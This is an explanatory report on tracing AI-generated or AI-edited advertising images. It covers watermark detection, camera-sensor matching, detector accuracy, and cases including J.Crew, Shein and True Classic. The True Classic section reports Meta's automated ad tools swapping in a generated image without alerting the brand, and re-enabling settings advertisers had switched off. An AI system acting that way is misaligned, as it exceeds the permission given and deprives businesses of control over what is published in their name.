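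Openly released models are the largest gap in SynthID's coverage. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computer, so its developer can't make sure that every picture gets a mark. *When AI Eats Itself* (2024) describes an invisible watermark in Stable Diffusion's reference script, the sample program released with the model. The script adds the mark after the model has made the picture, so the same model can produce unmarked pictures in other software. Google has not named Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, or Black Forest Labs, which releases the FLUX models, as a SynthID partner. A picture made on a designer's own computer with either company's open models would normally have no SynthID mark.

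This gap is a problem for human models who suspect that someone has copied them. Open AI models are a natural choice for face swaps or for tuning on one person's photographs, because users can modify them freely. The methods most likely to reproduce a particular person may therefore be among the least likely to leave a mark.

### Who can use the detector

Google first gave its SynthID Detector to journalists, media professionals and researchers in May 2025. On 7 October 2026, Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* that anyone could use it. The site is free and accepts images, video and audio. Simons (2026) found in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and Google confirmed there was no other way to access it.

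The site reads marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao. The earlier public checkers in Google's Gemini app and on OpenAI's site each recognised only marks from that company's own tools. When Lin Guanyi complained about Life8 in July 2026, he would have had to use both, as well as Meta's checker. A brand that relies on an old "no watermark found" result should therefore say which checker it used and when.

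Businesses can also check pictures in bulk. Google sells a detection service through its cloud platform, and OpenAI lets developers build its checker into their own products. An advertising platform could use these tools to test every upload, including images that no longer have their metadata.

### What a found mark shows

Detecting a SynthID mark is strong evidence that a SynthID-equipped tool processed the picture. In Google DeepMind's tests, the decoder detected about 99.98% of marks and wrongly flagged about 0.1% of unmarked pictures, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. The public detector may use a different threshold.

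AI tools also mark photographs that they have only edited, so Simons goes too far in writing that a mark almost guarantees that AI generated the file. The wording in Google's sample result, which Constantin quotes, is that the media "was made or edited with Google AI". OpenAI's checker looks for signs that its tools "processed" a file.

The difficulty arises because the encoder runs last. Suppose a retoucher uploads a photograph of a model on a beach and asks an AI tool to extend the sky. The tool produces a complete picture, and the encoder then writes its pattern over it. The encoder doesn't need information about which pixels came from the camera, so the model's untouched face can carry the mark as well as the new sky. A picture that the same tool generated entirely from text would get the same kind of mark.

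In Elii Emeghebo's dispute with Peter Jackson, a SynthID mark in the campaign picture would disprove a claim that nobody had used AI on it. It would not show that AI had changed his skin or eyes, since using AI to extend the background could leave the same mark. To show that, he would still need to compare the published picture with the original photograph.

According to Simons, Google has said that its detector can highlight the parts of an image that contain the mark. This helps most when the highlighted area is small. If only the head is marked, someone probably cut it out of an AI tool's output and pasted it onto a photograph. A mark across the whole picture is less informative, because AI may have made all of it or only one corner. But a small pasted part may be hard to detect, and Gowal and colleagues list partly marked media among the problems that still need work.

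If an agency has saved each draft, an examiner can run the detector on every one to find where the mark first appears. If the third draft has no mark and the fourth has one, the AI step almost certainly came between them, and comparing the two pictures will show whether the face changed at that point.

A SynthID mark is no more help than a pixel detector's flag in identifying whose pictures went into making an image. But finding one damages the brand's credibility if the brand has claimed that nobody used AI.

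### Whether a mark can lead to a user account

SynthID-O's 136-bit payload has ample room for an account number, since 33 bits are enough to give every person on Earth a different one. Gowal and colleagues write that the payload lets the system serve different generators and users, and that it has to distinguish between companies when several use the same watermarking service. This capacity isn't evidence that any provider puts account numbers in its images. The public checkers don't reveal account numbers, and according to OpenAI's help page, its tool does not identify who created the content or why.

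Reading an account number from the mark would also require better conditions than detecting whether the mark is present. Under the harshest combined changes, the decoder found 98% of marks but misread about one payload bit in ten, or about 14 of 136. A single uncorrected error could point to the wrong customer. A provider can reduce this risk by repeating a short number several times within the payload, but this leaves less space for other information.

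The provider's own records offer a more practical route. The mark identifies the company, which may have account logs like those an examiner would want in the Huffer case. Gowal and colleagues also describe storing a fingerprint of each generated picture in an internal database. A provider that does this can match the advertisement to the original output, even if the picture has been cropped. They add that such a database needs rules on how long to keep each entry, because false matches increase as it grows. A complainant who finds a mark should therefore quickly ask the provider to preserve its records, even if it refuses to name its customer without a court order.

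The account may not belong to the person who made the picture. Many apps send their users' requests to OpenAI through its API, so OpenAI's records may identify only the app's developer. The complainant then has to ask the developer which user sent the request.

### What a missing mark is worth

Suppose that 60% of generated advertising images and 99% of photographs show no readable mark. These figures are invented, and the remaining 1% of photographs are marked because someone edited them with AI. The likelihood ratio for a missing mark is

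0.60 / 0.99 ≈ 0.61.

If an image has an even chance of having been generated, finding the mark raises that chance to about 98%, because the detector is 40 times as likely to find a mark in a generated image as in one that wasn't generated (0.40 against 0.01). Not finding a mark lowers the chance only to about 38%, so a brand that publishes a negative detector result as proof that its picture is a photograph is relying on weak evidence.

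The 60% could arise because some tools add no mark and some marks become unreadable. Perhaps half of generated advertisements come from tools that add a mark, and the mark is still readable in 80% of those, so 40% of all generated advertisements show one. If every mark survived, a missing mark would lower the chance that an advertisement was generated from 50% to about 34%. If 90% of generated advertisements came from marking tools and 80% of marks still survived, a missing mark would lower it to about 22%. In this example, persuading more companies to mark their images would help more than making the marks tougher.

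AI retouching makes both a found mark and a missing mark less informative about whether AI generated the whole picture. If 20% of photographs showed a mark because retouchers had used marking tools, the ratio for a found mark would drop from 40 to 2. A missing mark would lower a 50% chance only to about 43%.

Like a missing credential, a missing mark is much more useful when a brand names its tool. Suppose a brand says ChatGPT made a face in August 2026, and the examiner has the file exactly as the brand says it downloaded it. If 95% of such files have a readable mark, compared with 1% of photographs, a missing mark is about 20 times as likely for a photograph (99%) as for a ChatGPT file (5%). If an ordinary photograph is the only alternative and the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the brand's account is true falls from 50% to about 5%. The brand could still have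 named the wrong tool by mistake, particularly if a supplier did the work. But it has to explain the discrepancy, and the ChatGPT account's history should show whether the picture was ever there.

When OpenAI's checker finds neither a watermark nor metadata, the result is inconclusive. An examiner who has only the published picture often finds neither, and has to look for other evidence in the image itself, as in the 2025 dispute over J.Crew's advertisements.

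## The J.Crew images, 2025: examining a file that carries no marks

In August 2025 the American clothing brand J.Crew published three Instagram posts to promote a collaboration with the shoe company Vans. The pictures imitate the brand's catalogues of the late 1980s and early 1990s. One man lounges on a sailing boat, another sketches in a painter's studio, and a third rides a bicycle and carries a camera. The captions didn't mention AI.

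The style blog that Futurism's *Slopwatch* credits with first spotting the errors in the pictures found them after receiving a tip. In Blackbird Spyplane's *J.Crew used A.I. to counterfeit their own vibes*, the article that broke the story, the writer admits to having glanced at the pictures for a couple of seconds and scrolled on. The writer and a few friends looked closely only after a contact passed on a claim from someone who knew how the images were made that they were AI-generated. PetaPixel's *J.Crew’s AI-Generated Fashion Images Look a Lot Like Real Photos* (2025) gives the same order of events.

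They found that the man on the boat seems to be a different man in the next picture, wearing the same outfit. The sketching man's right foot bends backwards under him. A paint mark on his shoe is lower in one picture than in another, and the stripes on his shirt are blurred in one and crisp in the next. A friend's father who sails noticed that the boat's safety lines stop short, leaving a gap that a person could fall through.

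The writer then traced the images to Sam Finn, who calls himself an "AI photographer". Finn's agency credited him with the images on its website and on LinkedIn, and tagged them #AI. On 26 August J.Crew edited its captions to credit Finn with the "digital art", still without mentioning AI. J.Crew told Blackbird Spyplane that it was "always exploring new forms of creative expression", and 6abc's *J.Crew under fire for alleged use of AI models* (2025) reports a similar statement to The Cut. Aperture's *Fashion Photography’s AI Reckoning* later reported that J.Crew "eventually admitted" the campaign was Finn's work. In the statements quoted, however, J.Crew did not say how he made the pictures. The agency's tag is the best public evidence of how he made them, because an agency has little reason to attach that label to a client's ordinary photographs.

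The errors alone are weaker evidence than they look because, as with the similarities Melanie Kieback listed, people had gone looking for them. A fairer test would mix the three posts with genuine catalogue photographs and show them all to people who had not heard the tip. They would probably still notice some errors, such as those in the bicycle, which neither a lens nor ordinary retouching would cause. A reader who knows bicycles pointed out in the comments that the two pedal arms, which should form a straight line, point to twelve o'clock and half past four, and that most of the chain is missing.

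None of this shows what Finn gave his tools. Blackbird Spyplane thought the cycling picture was nearly identical in composition to J.Crew's spring 1998 catalogue cover, but the same reader objected that the cover shows a standing rider balancing a passenger. Finn had not answered questions about his inputs when the article appeared. He has said that for other work he used Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and ComfyUI, a program for running open models. SynthID did not yet cover other companies' images, and Instagram removes most metadata, so anyone testing the posts had to work from the pixels.

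### Looking for impossible things

Visual inspection needs a sharp copy of the image and time, but no reference material. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) sorts the usual errors into five groups. Anatomical errors include the backward foot. Functional errors are garbled lettering and objects that could not work, such as the bicycle. The other three groups are violations of physics, an overly polished style, and scenes that make no historical or cultural sense.

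Physical errors are the easiest to check objectively. In sunlight, an examiner can draw a straight line from a point on a shadow through the part of the object that cast it. All such lines in a picture should either meet at one point, which may be outside the frame, or run parallel. If the line through a man's elbow misses the point where the others meet, the same sun did not cast his shadow. Perspective allows a similar test. The planks of a straight dock are parallel, so their edges should converge on a single vanishing point in the picture. Fashion shoots complicate both tests, because a studio may use several lamps that each cast their own shadows, and a wide lens bends straight edges. A retoucher who manually moves a model within the picture also breaks the geometry without using AI.

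People's measured accuracy at spotting AI-generated images varies widely with the pictures used. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports that 165 people were right 54% of the time on difficult examples, with generated images from Midjourney, after looking at each image for about seven seconds. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,667 adults averaged 85% on face portraits. People in their twenties scored about 88% and people in their sixties about 66%. Those portraits were clean files that two generators had made in July 2025.

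Training helps somewhat. Kamali and colleagues tested 32 US intelligence analysts before and after a 30-minute lesson, and their accuracy rose from 72% by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). Most of the gain came from calling fewer real photographs fake. In several earlier studies, training had made people more suspicious of real pictures, which in a dispute like this would mean more false accusations against photographers. However, the lesson used images from 2024-era tools, and its list of errors is going out of date. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows images that successive leading generators made from the same prompt between 2022 and late 2025, and the later ones are much more realistic. A clear impossibility is still good evidence that someone generated or altered a picture, but a picture without one could be real, altered or generated.

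### Traces of compression

Saving a picture as a JPEG leaves a regular trace. The program divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step size, and larger steps produce smaller files.

Saving a picture a second time with a different rounding step leaves gaps in its values. If the first save rounds values to multiples of 5, only 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and so on remain. A second save that rounds to multiples of 3 turns these into 0, 6, 9, 15, 21, 24 and 30. The values 3, 12, 18 and 27 are then almost absent, although a picture saved only once, in multiples of 3, would contain many of them. An examiner who counts the values can therefore detect the earlier save.

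The gaps can also expose a local edit. If someone opens a JPEG photograph, pastes in a new head and saves the result, the rest of the picture has been saved twice and the head perhaps only once. The gaps will then appear everywhere except in the head. Even if the head came from another JPEG, its 8-pixel grid will probably not line up with the grid around it.

This test needs only the file, but the file must be close to the one the editor saved. Resizing shifts the grid, and heavy final compression can hide the earlier traces. Two saves are normal for an advertisement, so only a difference between areas counts as a sign of editing. If an AI editor redraws the whole picture, every area has the same history and the test shows no difference.

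### Matching a photograph to its camera

A brand that did photograph someone can offer stronger evidence than an argument about errors. Small manufacturing flaws make each pixel in a camera's sensor respond slightly too strongly or too weakly to light, and no two sensors have exactly the same flaws. A pixel that reads 1% too high records 202 instead of 200 in a bright area and 50.5 instead of 50 in a dark one. These differences are too small to see, but the same pattern is in every picture the sensor takes. Specialists call it photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. *Forensic Camera Identification* (2024) dates the first method for extracting it from photographs to 2005.

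Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, set out the standard test:

1. The examiner collects pictures that are known to come from the camera. This study used 20 per phone.
2. Software makes a smoothed copy D of each picture I and subtracts it, which leaves the noise: R = I − D.
3. The software combines the noise from all n pictures into one estimate of the sensor's pattern:

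   K = (R₁D₁ + R₂D₂ + … + RₙDₙ) / (D₁² + D₂² + … + Dₙ²)

   Random noise differs from picture to picture and mostly cancels out, while the sensor's flaws add up. Bright pictures count for more because the flaws are larger in them.
4. The software subtracts the average of each row and column from K, to remove patterns that come from the camera's electronics and would appear in other cameras too.
5. It extracts the noise from the disputed picture in the same way and multiplies K by that picture, which predicts how strong each flaw should be there.
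6. It measures how well the noise and the prediction agree when they lie exactly on top of each other, and again with one shifted sideways or up and down by every possible amount. The score is

   score = C₀² / average of C²,

   where C₀ is the agreement without a shift and the average covers the shifted positions. If C₀ is negative, the score gets a minus sign.
7. A score above a threshold counts as a match. A common threshold in older work was 60.

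Step 1 is why a picture alone is not enough. The flaws arise by accident during manufacture, so nobody can work out the pattern without the camera or other pictures from it. If the photographer has sold the camera, pictures from earlier shoots will do. The reference pictures should come from a source the brand does not control, such as another client's archive, or the examiner should take them with the camera. Otherwise the brand could supply twenty pictures made by the same software rather than by a camera.

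Step 6 is the reason for insisting on the original. The comparison works pixel by pixel, and resizing an advertisement blends neighbouring pixels. Cropping moves the pattern, but an examiner can correct for this by searching for the right position. Skin retouching smooths away the faint noise that the test measures. A low score on a finished advertisement is therefore weak evidence of whether a camera took the picture.

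Even original files from recent phones are now hard to trace to a particular phone. Phones merge several exposures and clean up the result, which leaves patterns that all phones of one model share. *A leak in PRNU based source identification* (2020) had found that fingerprints on recent devices were not always unique. Loison and colleagues tested 600 pictures from 30 phones: ten Google Pixel 10 Pro or Pro XL, ten Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra and ten iPhone 17 Pro Max. To keep false matches between phones of the same model and software at 5%, they had to set thresholds between 213 and 2,652, far above the old threshold of 60. At those thresholds, the test matched only 11% of the pictures from iPhones running iOS 26.1 to the right phone. A match for one of those iPhones therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2, which makes it nearly worthless as evidence.

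To correct for this, they subtract the average score that the picture gets against the other phones of the same model and software, so that only the part of the pattern specific to one phone counts. This raised the iPhone figure from 11% to 94%, and the ratio to about 19. The Pixel 10 Pro figure rose less, from 51% to 60%. The sensor's own pattern evidently survives the phone's processing. However, no group contained more than six phones, and the corrected score relies on the true camera being among the candidates, which is the point in dispute when a brand produces a phone. The researchers call the method unsuitable for real cases in its present form.

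Most fashion photographers use larger cameras, which do less of this processing, but Adobe's software can also cause false matches. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) mentions earlier work by Butora and Bas, which traced many false matches to patterns the software adds when it converts a camera's raw file, the unprocessed sensor data, into an ordinary picture. Two photographers with different cameras and the same software could therefore appear to have used the same camera. In the Samsung study, working from raw images prevented the false matches, so an examiner should distrust a match that rests only on exported JPEGs.

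If an examiner has the raw file, the right camera and independent reference pictures, a high score is very strong evidence that the camera's sensor recorded the picture. It doesn't quite prove that a model stood in front of the lens, because someone can photograph a generated face on a screen. A skilled forger who has enough pictures from a camera can also estimate its sensor pattern and add it to a generated image. The rest of the shoot is the best evidence against both possibilities.

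An examiner can also test one area of the image at a time, which would be useful to a model in Akshay Raju's position in the Huffer dispute. If the body in a high-resolution advertisement matches the photographer's camera and the head doesn't, the agency kept the photographed body and replaced the head. If nothing matches, the tool may have redrawn the whole figure, or the export may have destroyed the pattern.

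### Traces of the generator

Image generators leave a pattern of their own. Many of them remove noise from a much smaller, compressed version of the picture instead of working on pixels directly, and a separate network called a decoder then expands the result to full size. Such a generator can therefore produce only images that its decoder can output.

*Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) measured how reliably a picture can be traced to the decoder that produced it. The test compresses a picture, expands it again with a candidate decoder and compares the copy with the original. A picture that came from that decoder hardly changes, while a photograph changes more because it was never limited to what the decoder can produce. With the exact decoders of four versions of Stable Diffusion, the test caught 94–100% of their images while wrongly flagging 5% of photographs. With nearly identical versions of the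 same decoders, it caught only 7–42%.

This sensitivity helps identify the tool. If one decoder out of eight gives a strong result and similar decoders do not, the picture probably passed through that one. The examiner needs a copy of the decoder, which is easy to get for open models and usually impossible for closed ones, so the method works best on open models, which often leave no SynthID mark. But it points only to a family of generators. People who tune an open model on someone's portraits usually leave the decoder unchanged, so a tuned copy and the public version would give the same result.

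The trace is also fragile. Resizing a picture once and saving it again as a JPEG, or blurring it mildly, lowered the scores of Pandey's trained detectors by 19 to 27 percentage points. On pictures from the web, the simpler test didn't work with any of the decoders he tried. An examiner with the files that Finn delivered could reasonably try the Stable Diffusion decoders on them, but running the same test on copies saved from Instagram would probably be a waste of time.

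### How detectors do on pictures from the web

Most commercial detectors do not identify a decoder. Their developers train a network on large numbers of photographs and generated pictures, and the network learns whatever separates the two, which may have nothing to do with generation. Pandey found that every real photograph in Chameleon, a popular test collection, is exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 generated images is. A detector could therefore get an almost perfect score on Chameleon by checking only the width of each image.

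The most useful recent figures come from *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 24 systems on 600 generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, each with documentary evidence of AI use, and 638 credited photographs of similar subjects. The table shows results for five of the systems. The last two columns are likelihood ratios calculated from the first two.

| System | AI images detected | Photographs wrongly flagged | Ratio for a flag | Ratio for no flag |
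|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (general AI model) | 60.0% | 1.6% | 38 | 0.41 |
| PE-518 (detector) | 22.8% | 1.7% | 13 | 0.79 |
| B-Free (detector) | 36.3% | 3.1% | 12 | 0.66 |
| FakeVLM (AI model trained for forensics) | 66.5% | 49.5% | 1.3 | 0.66 |
| PGC (detector) | 15.5% | 14.6% | 1.1 | 0.99 |

A flag from any of the first three systems is decent evidence of AI use. PGC's flags are almost useless as evidence, and FakeVLM catches the most AI images in this table largely because it flags half of all the images. The absence of a flag from any system is weak evidence that an image is a photograph. The ten specialised visual detectors found 28% of the AI images on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. PE-518's balanced accuracy (the mean of its success rates on AI images and on photographs) averaged 95% over eight older collections but was only 61% here.

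Detectors do much better on some other collections taken from the web. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2025) introduced a set of 10,000 real and generated pictures from four social platforms. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the detector OmniAID found 95% of the generated pictures in that set and wrongly flagged 4% of the photographs. On their own newer collection, it found 31% and wrongly flagged 6%. The older set takes its AI images from accounts that openly share such work, while Yu and colleagues' collection consists mostly of pictures that fact-checkers or reporters had to investigate, many of them small edits. It is hard to know which set advertisements resemble more. The newer collection includes one image from a Mango campaign that the company disclosed as generated, and 16 of the 24 systems tested classified it as a photograph. One picture can't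 establish an error rate, but polished advertising photographs and polished generated images do look alike.

The general AI models' good results may not carry over to fashion either, because these models rely partly on clues that a picture of a person in a jacket doesn't offer. Their verdicts depend partly on whether the event in a picture could have happened. One model correctly rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, in part because it had information that the sign survived. On 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of generation, such as a watermark, and the text describing the claim, the models' detection rate fell by 45 percentage points.

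The same kind of model does very well on plain portraits. Kim and colleagues tested 19 of them on 198 portraits, a third of which were photographs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8% balanced accuracy, better than people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 detected all 132 generated faces but also labelled 23% of the photographs as AI. When a model errs in this direction, its verdict that an image is a photograph is more informative than its verdict that an image is AI, because it would rarely call a generated face a photograph. But across all 19 models, about one picture in four got a different answer at least once when the researchers changed the practice examples or reran the test. An expert who relies on such a model should run it many times and report every answer.

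*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes the biggest recent contest, with a collection of 108,750 photographs and 185,750 generated images from 42 generators, and 36 kinds of distortion such as blur and compression. The organisers ranked the 20 final teams by how well their scores put generated images above real ones. That is a sensible way to compare methods, but it sets no threshold and so gives no false positive rate. The contest also covers only images made from text, so it leaves out retouched photographs.

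### Retouching and partial edits

AI retouching causes both false positives and false negatives in detectors. When a repainting tool changes one area of a photograph, it often passes the whole picture through its compressor and decoder. This slightly alters the untouched areas too, and some detectors react to those changes. Pandey put real photographs through a decoder without editing them. Detectors trained on generated images flagged 15–25% of these copies, and one trained to find decoder traces flagged 98%. A photograph of a real model with a repainted background could therefore be classified as "AI" or "real" depending on which detector the expert used.

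*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) tested the opposite case, in which the new patch sits inside the original, unaltered photograph. Careful retouchers routinely produce such files by putting the AI patch on its own layer above the photograph. Two commercial services fell to about 55% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. One of them, Sightengine, caught 68% of the edited pictures after ordinary JPEG compression but only 12% of those with the original surroundings restored. It wrongly flagged about 1% of unedited photographs, so a flag was still useful evidence of editing. A clean result was about 0.9 times as likely for an edited picture as for an unedited one, so it gave the examiner almost no evidence either way.

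Locating an edit is harder than detecting one. Yu and colleagues tested 24 systems on 20 AI-edited photographs and their originals. In 17 of the 20 pairs, most systems accepted both pictures as real. The best system, Gemini, got both right in eight pairs. On an easier test, where a visual detector only had to give the edited picture the higher score, the best three each succeeded in 14 of the 20 pairs. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 6% of the time. A detector that cannot reliably score an edit above its original is unlikely to show accurately which parts were changed.

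An examiner who has the original file doesn't need most of this. They can line up the two files and subtract one from the other to see what changed and by how much. Elii Emeghebo would need this comparison in his dispute with Peter Jackson. The editing records could then show which tool made the changes.

### A committee of algorithms for the courts

If single detectors are unreliable, combining several may help. A Canadian team is trying this for the courts with a system in which several leading algorithms vote on whether AI made an item of evidence. The team wants the tool to be free, open-source and usable by judges and people without lawyers. Its funding comes from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. EconoTimes' *Grossman Says Court AI Tool Failed to Produce Useful Results* (2026) reports that the institute announced $700,000 over two years for each of two research networks.

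The co-director, Maura Grossman, is a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who also teaches law. In October 2026, near the project's halfway point, she said she had tried the system twice in real situations, and both times the algorithms' results did not agree enough to be helpful, according to The Canadian Press' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is ‘challenging’* (2026). EconoTimes calls the laboratory results "more encouraging", but neither report gives a figure, so the size of the difference is unclear. Two attempts are also too few to estimate a failure rate.

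A majority vote among detectors can work in the laboratory and fail outside it, because voting strengthens whatever the detectors tend to do, including their mistakes. Suppose five detectors make independent errors. If each catches 70% of generated images, a majority catches 84%. If each catches only 30%, about what the visual detectors managed on Yu and colleagues' collection, a majority catches 16%. Real detectors' errors are also not independent. Of the 600 AI images in that collection, 96 fooled at least three quarters of the systems in each of the three families, so adding detectors from another of those families would not have helped the vote catch them.

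A hung vote is still better than a confident wrong answer, provided the tool reports that the vote was hung. Grossman told The Canadian Press that the team has become more modest about any single tool being the answer, and that someone would still have to testify to the reasons for a conclusion. She said part of the difficulty is that a picture that has been through social media and a chain of emails differs from the one its maker saved, and "chances are the original copy is gone three years later", when the lawsuit arrives. A brand that hires real models can avoid losing the originals at very little cost by keeping the raw files from each shoot, including unused frames, for as long as anyone could sue over the campaign.

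## Shein and True Classic, 2025: when the advertiser says someone else made the image

Many brands have no raw files to keep because someone else supplied the finished picture. On 2 September 2025, people began sharing a screenshot from the website of Shein, the fast-fashion retailer, showing a smiling young man in a white floral shirt who looked like Luigi Mangione. Mangione was very unlikely to have posed for the picture, because he was in jail in Brooklyn awaiting trial for the killing of UnitedHealthcare chief executive Brian Thompson. He had pleaded not guilty.

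In a statement quoted by Good Morning America, Shein said that the image was "provided by a third-party vendor and was removed immediately upon discovery". It promised to investigate and to take action against the vendor. The statement did not mention AI. CP24 (2025) said the picture appeared to be an edited image of Mangione, while PetaPixel's *‘AI Image’ of Luigi Mangione Modeling a Shirt Appears on Shein Website* (2025) noted that the fingers of one hand were wrong. The fingers are fair evidence that a tool generated or altered at least that part of the picture, but they don't show who used the tool.

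### The 99.9% match

The BBC used facial recognition software to compare the face with Mangione's and got a 99.9% match, according to Particle.news' *Shein Pulls Shirt Listing*. Experts cautioned that the low-resolution image might be AI-generated or otherwise manipulated, and nobody had confirmed its origin.

The score does not mean that there was a 99.9% chance that someone had used Mangione's photograph. As in the Life8 dispute, its weight depends on the program's false match rate and the number of comparisons. Suppose that a retailer displays 100,000 different generated faces, that shoppers would recognise any of 1,000 famous people, and that the false match rate is 1 in a million (all three figures are invented). The expected number of chance matches is

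100,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 100.

Coincidence is still not the most likely explanation. News sites had published Mangione's face for months, so whoever made the picture could easily have uploaded a photograph of him or typed his name into a prompt. The score can't distinguish between these two methods, but an examiner could look for a published photograph with the same tilt of the head, smile and lighting, which would point to an upload. The score would also be the same whether a vendor or a Shein employee had made the picture, so its likelihood ratio is 1 on the point Shein disputed.

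### What "third-party vendor" leaves open

A vendor that provides a picture may have bought it from a studio or copied it from another shop's listing. So Shein's statement describes only the last step before the picture reached its website.

The statement didn't name the vendor either. Particle.news reports that archived copies of the listing identify the seller as Manfinity, which did not respond to reporters. Latin Times calls Manfinity an external supplier and treats it as the vendor in the statement, but a name on a listing can be a shop, a manufacturer or just a clothing label. The public trademark register would show who owns the name. If Shein owns it, an outside vendor could still have supplied the picture, but Shein's own staff would be more likely to have handled it before publication.

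Whether Shein removed the listing immediately, as claimed, depends on when it discovered the picture. Three of the four sizes had sold out before the listing disappeared, and it is unclear when the shirt first went on sale, according to The Nightly's *Shein faces backlash as likeness of accused murderer Luigi Mangione models shirt*. An archived page proves that a listing was online when the archive copied it, but the listing may be much older. Shein's upload log would show when the picture arrived, which account sent it and whether an employee approved it.

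### True Classic and the platform's own tools

The menswear brand True Classic blamed Meta. The brand normally aims its Meta advertisements at men aged 30 to 45, and a successful one showed a millennial man in a matching fleece set. Business Insider reported in October 2025 that Meta had replaced him with an AI-generated picture of a smiling grandmother in an armchair. Briefly's *Meta's AI tools are going rogue* reports that Bryan Cano, the brand's head of marketing, said the new version ran for three days before customers pointed it out.

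The change came from Advantage+, Meta's set of automated advertising tools. An advertiser uploads a picture and some text. Depending on the settings, the software can then crop the picture, extend the background, rewrite the text or generate a new image, and it tests versions on different viewers. Viewers may therefore see a different picture from the one the advertiser approved. Common Thread Collective, a marketing agency, warns on its blog that Meta sends no alert when it modifies an advertisement, so a brand has to compare its own files with the live versions.

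True Classic's explanation is unusually easy to test, because a brand has to upload a picture from its computer before using it in an advertisement. If the advertising account's complete upload history contains the man in the fleece but not the grandmother, Meta's software almost certainly made her. Meta's records should also show that its software generated the image. A mark from a Meta image tool would be weaker evidence, since a brand's employees can use Meta's tools too.

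It is harder to establish whether the brand had agreed to the change. Shopifreaks' *Meta Advantage+ is forcing unwanted AI creative on brands* (2026) relays complaints that the settings turned on by themselves after advertisers had explicitly opted out. AI CERTs reports that Rok Hladnik, who runs the agency Flat Circle, described switching them off again every week. But Ashley Banks of the agency Iced Media told Glossy that she had seen no other AI-generated advertisements go out without the advertiser's consent. Iced is an official partner of Meta, so it has a reason to judge Meta generously, but it also manages advertising for many brands.

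The two sides may have different ideas of consent. If a setting is on by default and nobody at the brand turns it off, Meta's records could show permission that the head of marketing never knowingly gave. A history of the account's settings would help if it records whether a person or Meta's system made each change.

The grandmother apparently didn't resemble any particular person. Glossy describes a case closer to a dispute over likeness, in which the clothing brand Snag complained that Meta's altered advertisements made larger models thinner and replaced Black models with white women. As in the Huffer advertisements, a model could see her own pose and outfit with another woman's face, even if nobody at the brand had edited the photograph. The brand's denial would be sincere, but the source image would still be her photograph, which the brand had uploaded to a system that could change it.

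Platforms also alter pictures outside advertising. *unwanted AI images are freaking people out* (Foley, 2026) describes complaints that services such as Tinder and Reddit generate or edit users' photos without their consent. An examiner who finds signs of AI in a picture copied from a platform therefore shouldn't assume that the person who posted it used an AI tool.

### The advertisements with Emily Schuman's face

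It is much less clear who made the advertisements that used Emily Schuman's face. Besides the Gala picture of her with the weight-loss drug, SmarterArticles describes a darker-haired version of her applying foundation for the cosmetics brand Meroda, and generated TikTok images promoting the blood-testing company Superpower. Her followers noticed the Gala advertisement first and wrote to ask about the sponsorship. The Meroda advertisement was still circulating when the *Guardian* reported on the case in September 2026.

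SmarterArticles reports no response from any of the three companies. Each company could have ordered the advertisement bearing its name. An agency could have made it without explaining where the face came from, or an affiliate, an independent seller who earns a commission on each sale, could have made it without asking anyone. Someone unconnected with the company could also have used its name without permission. None of these explanations can be shown to be more likely from the pictures alone. Alice Marwick of the research institute Data & Society told the *Guardian* that influencers are easy to replicate because so much footage of them is online, so the maker needed no special access to Schuman.

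The link in an advertisement is often better evidence than the face. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, followed the links from deepfake videos (realistic AI imitations) of academics. According to Full Fact's *Revealed*, the links led to a website selling supplements from Wellness Nest, and journalists at LBC and the French newspaper *20 Minutes* had found links to the same company. A link like this shows who stands to make the sale, but it doesn't prove that the seller ordered the video. Affiliate links usually contain a code for the partner who earns the commission, so a complainant should copy the whole address, including any characters at the end that look meaningless.

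Impostors make only some of these advertisements. Juul (2026), in *Ulovligt på flere niveauer*, reports that legitimate Danish companies had started using AI-generated people and invented customer stories. The Danish fact-checking outlet TjekDet showed three examples to the country's consumer council, which judged all three misleading.

### How to trace an image's path

An examiner usually traces a published picture back to whoever uploaded it, then to whoever supplied it, and finally to whoever made it. Outsiders can start this trace but can rarely follow it all the way to the maker.

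| Record | What it can show | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| The advertisement or listing | The face, the seller's name, the link | Anyone while it is online, and later anyone with a saved copy |
| Advertising library | The advertiser's account, the dates, sometimes who paid | Anyone |
| Earlier copies of the picture | Possible source images | Anyone |
| Advertiser identity check | Who opened the account | The platform, which may publish a verified name |
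| Upload record | The account, the time and the exact file | The platform, and partly the account holder |
| Settings history | Whether the platform could alter the picture, and who allowed it | The platform and the advertiser |
| Vendor contract and invoice | Who ordered the picture and what they paid for | The brand and the vendor |
| Edit history | The steps that produced the face | Whoever made the picture |

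#### Saving the advertisement first

Taking down an advertisement, as a complainant naturally wants, can destroy evidence. In May 2025 the actress Jamie Lee Curtis objected to a fake advertisement that put new words into footage of an interview she gave MSNBC. She could identify the source footage, but after the advertisement disappeared, it was no longer clear which product it had promoted, according to Fortune (2025).

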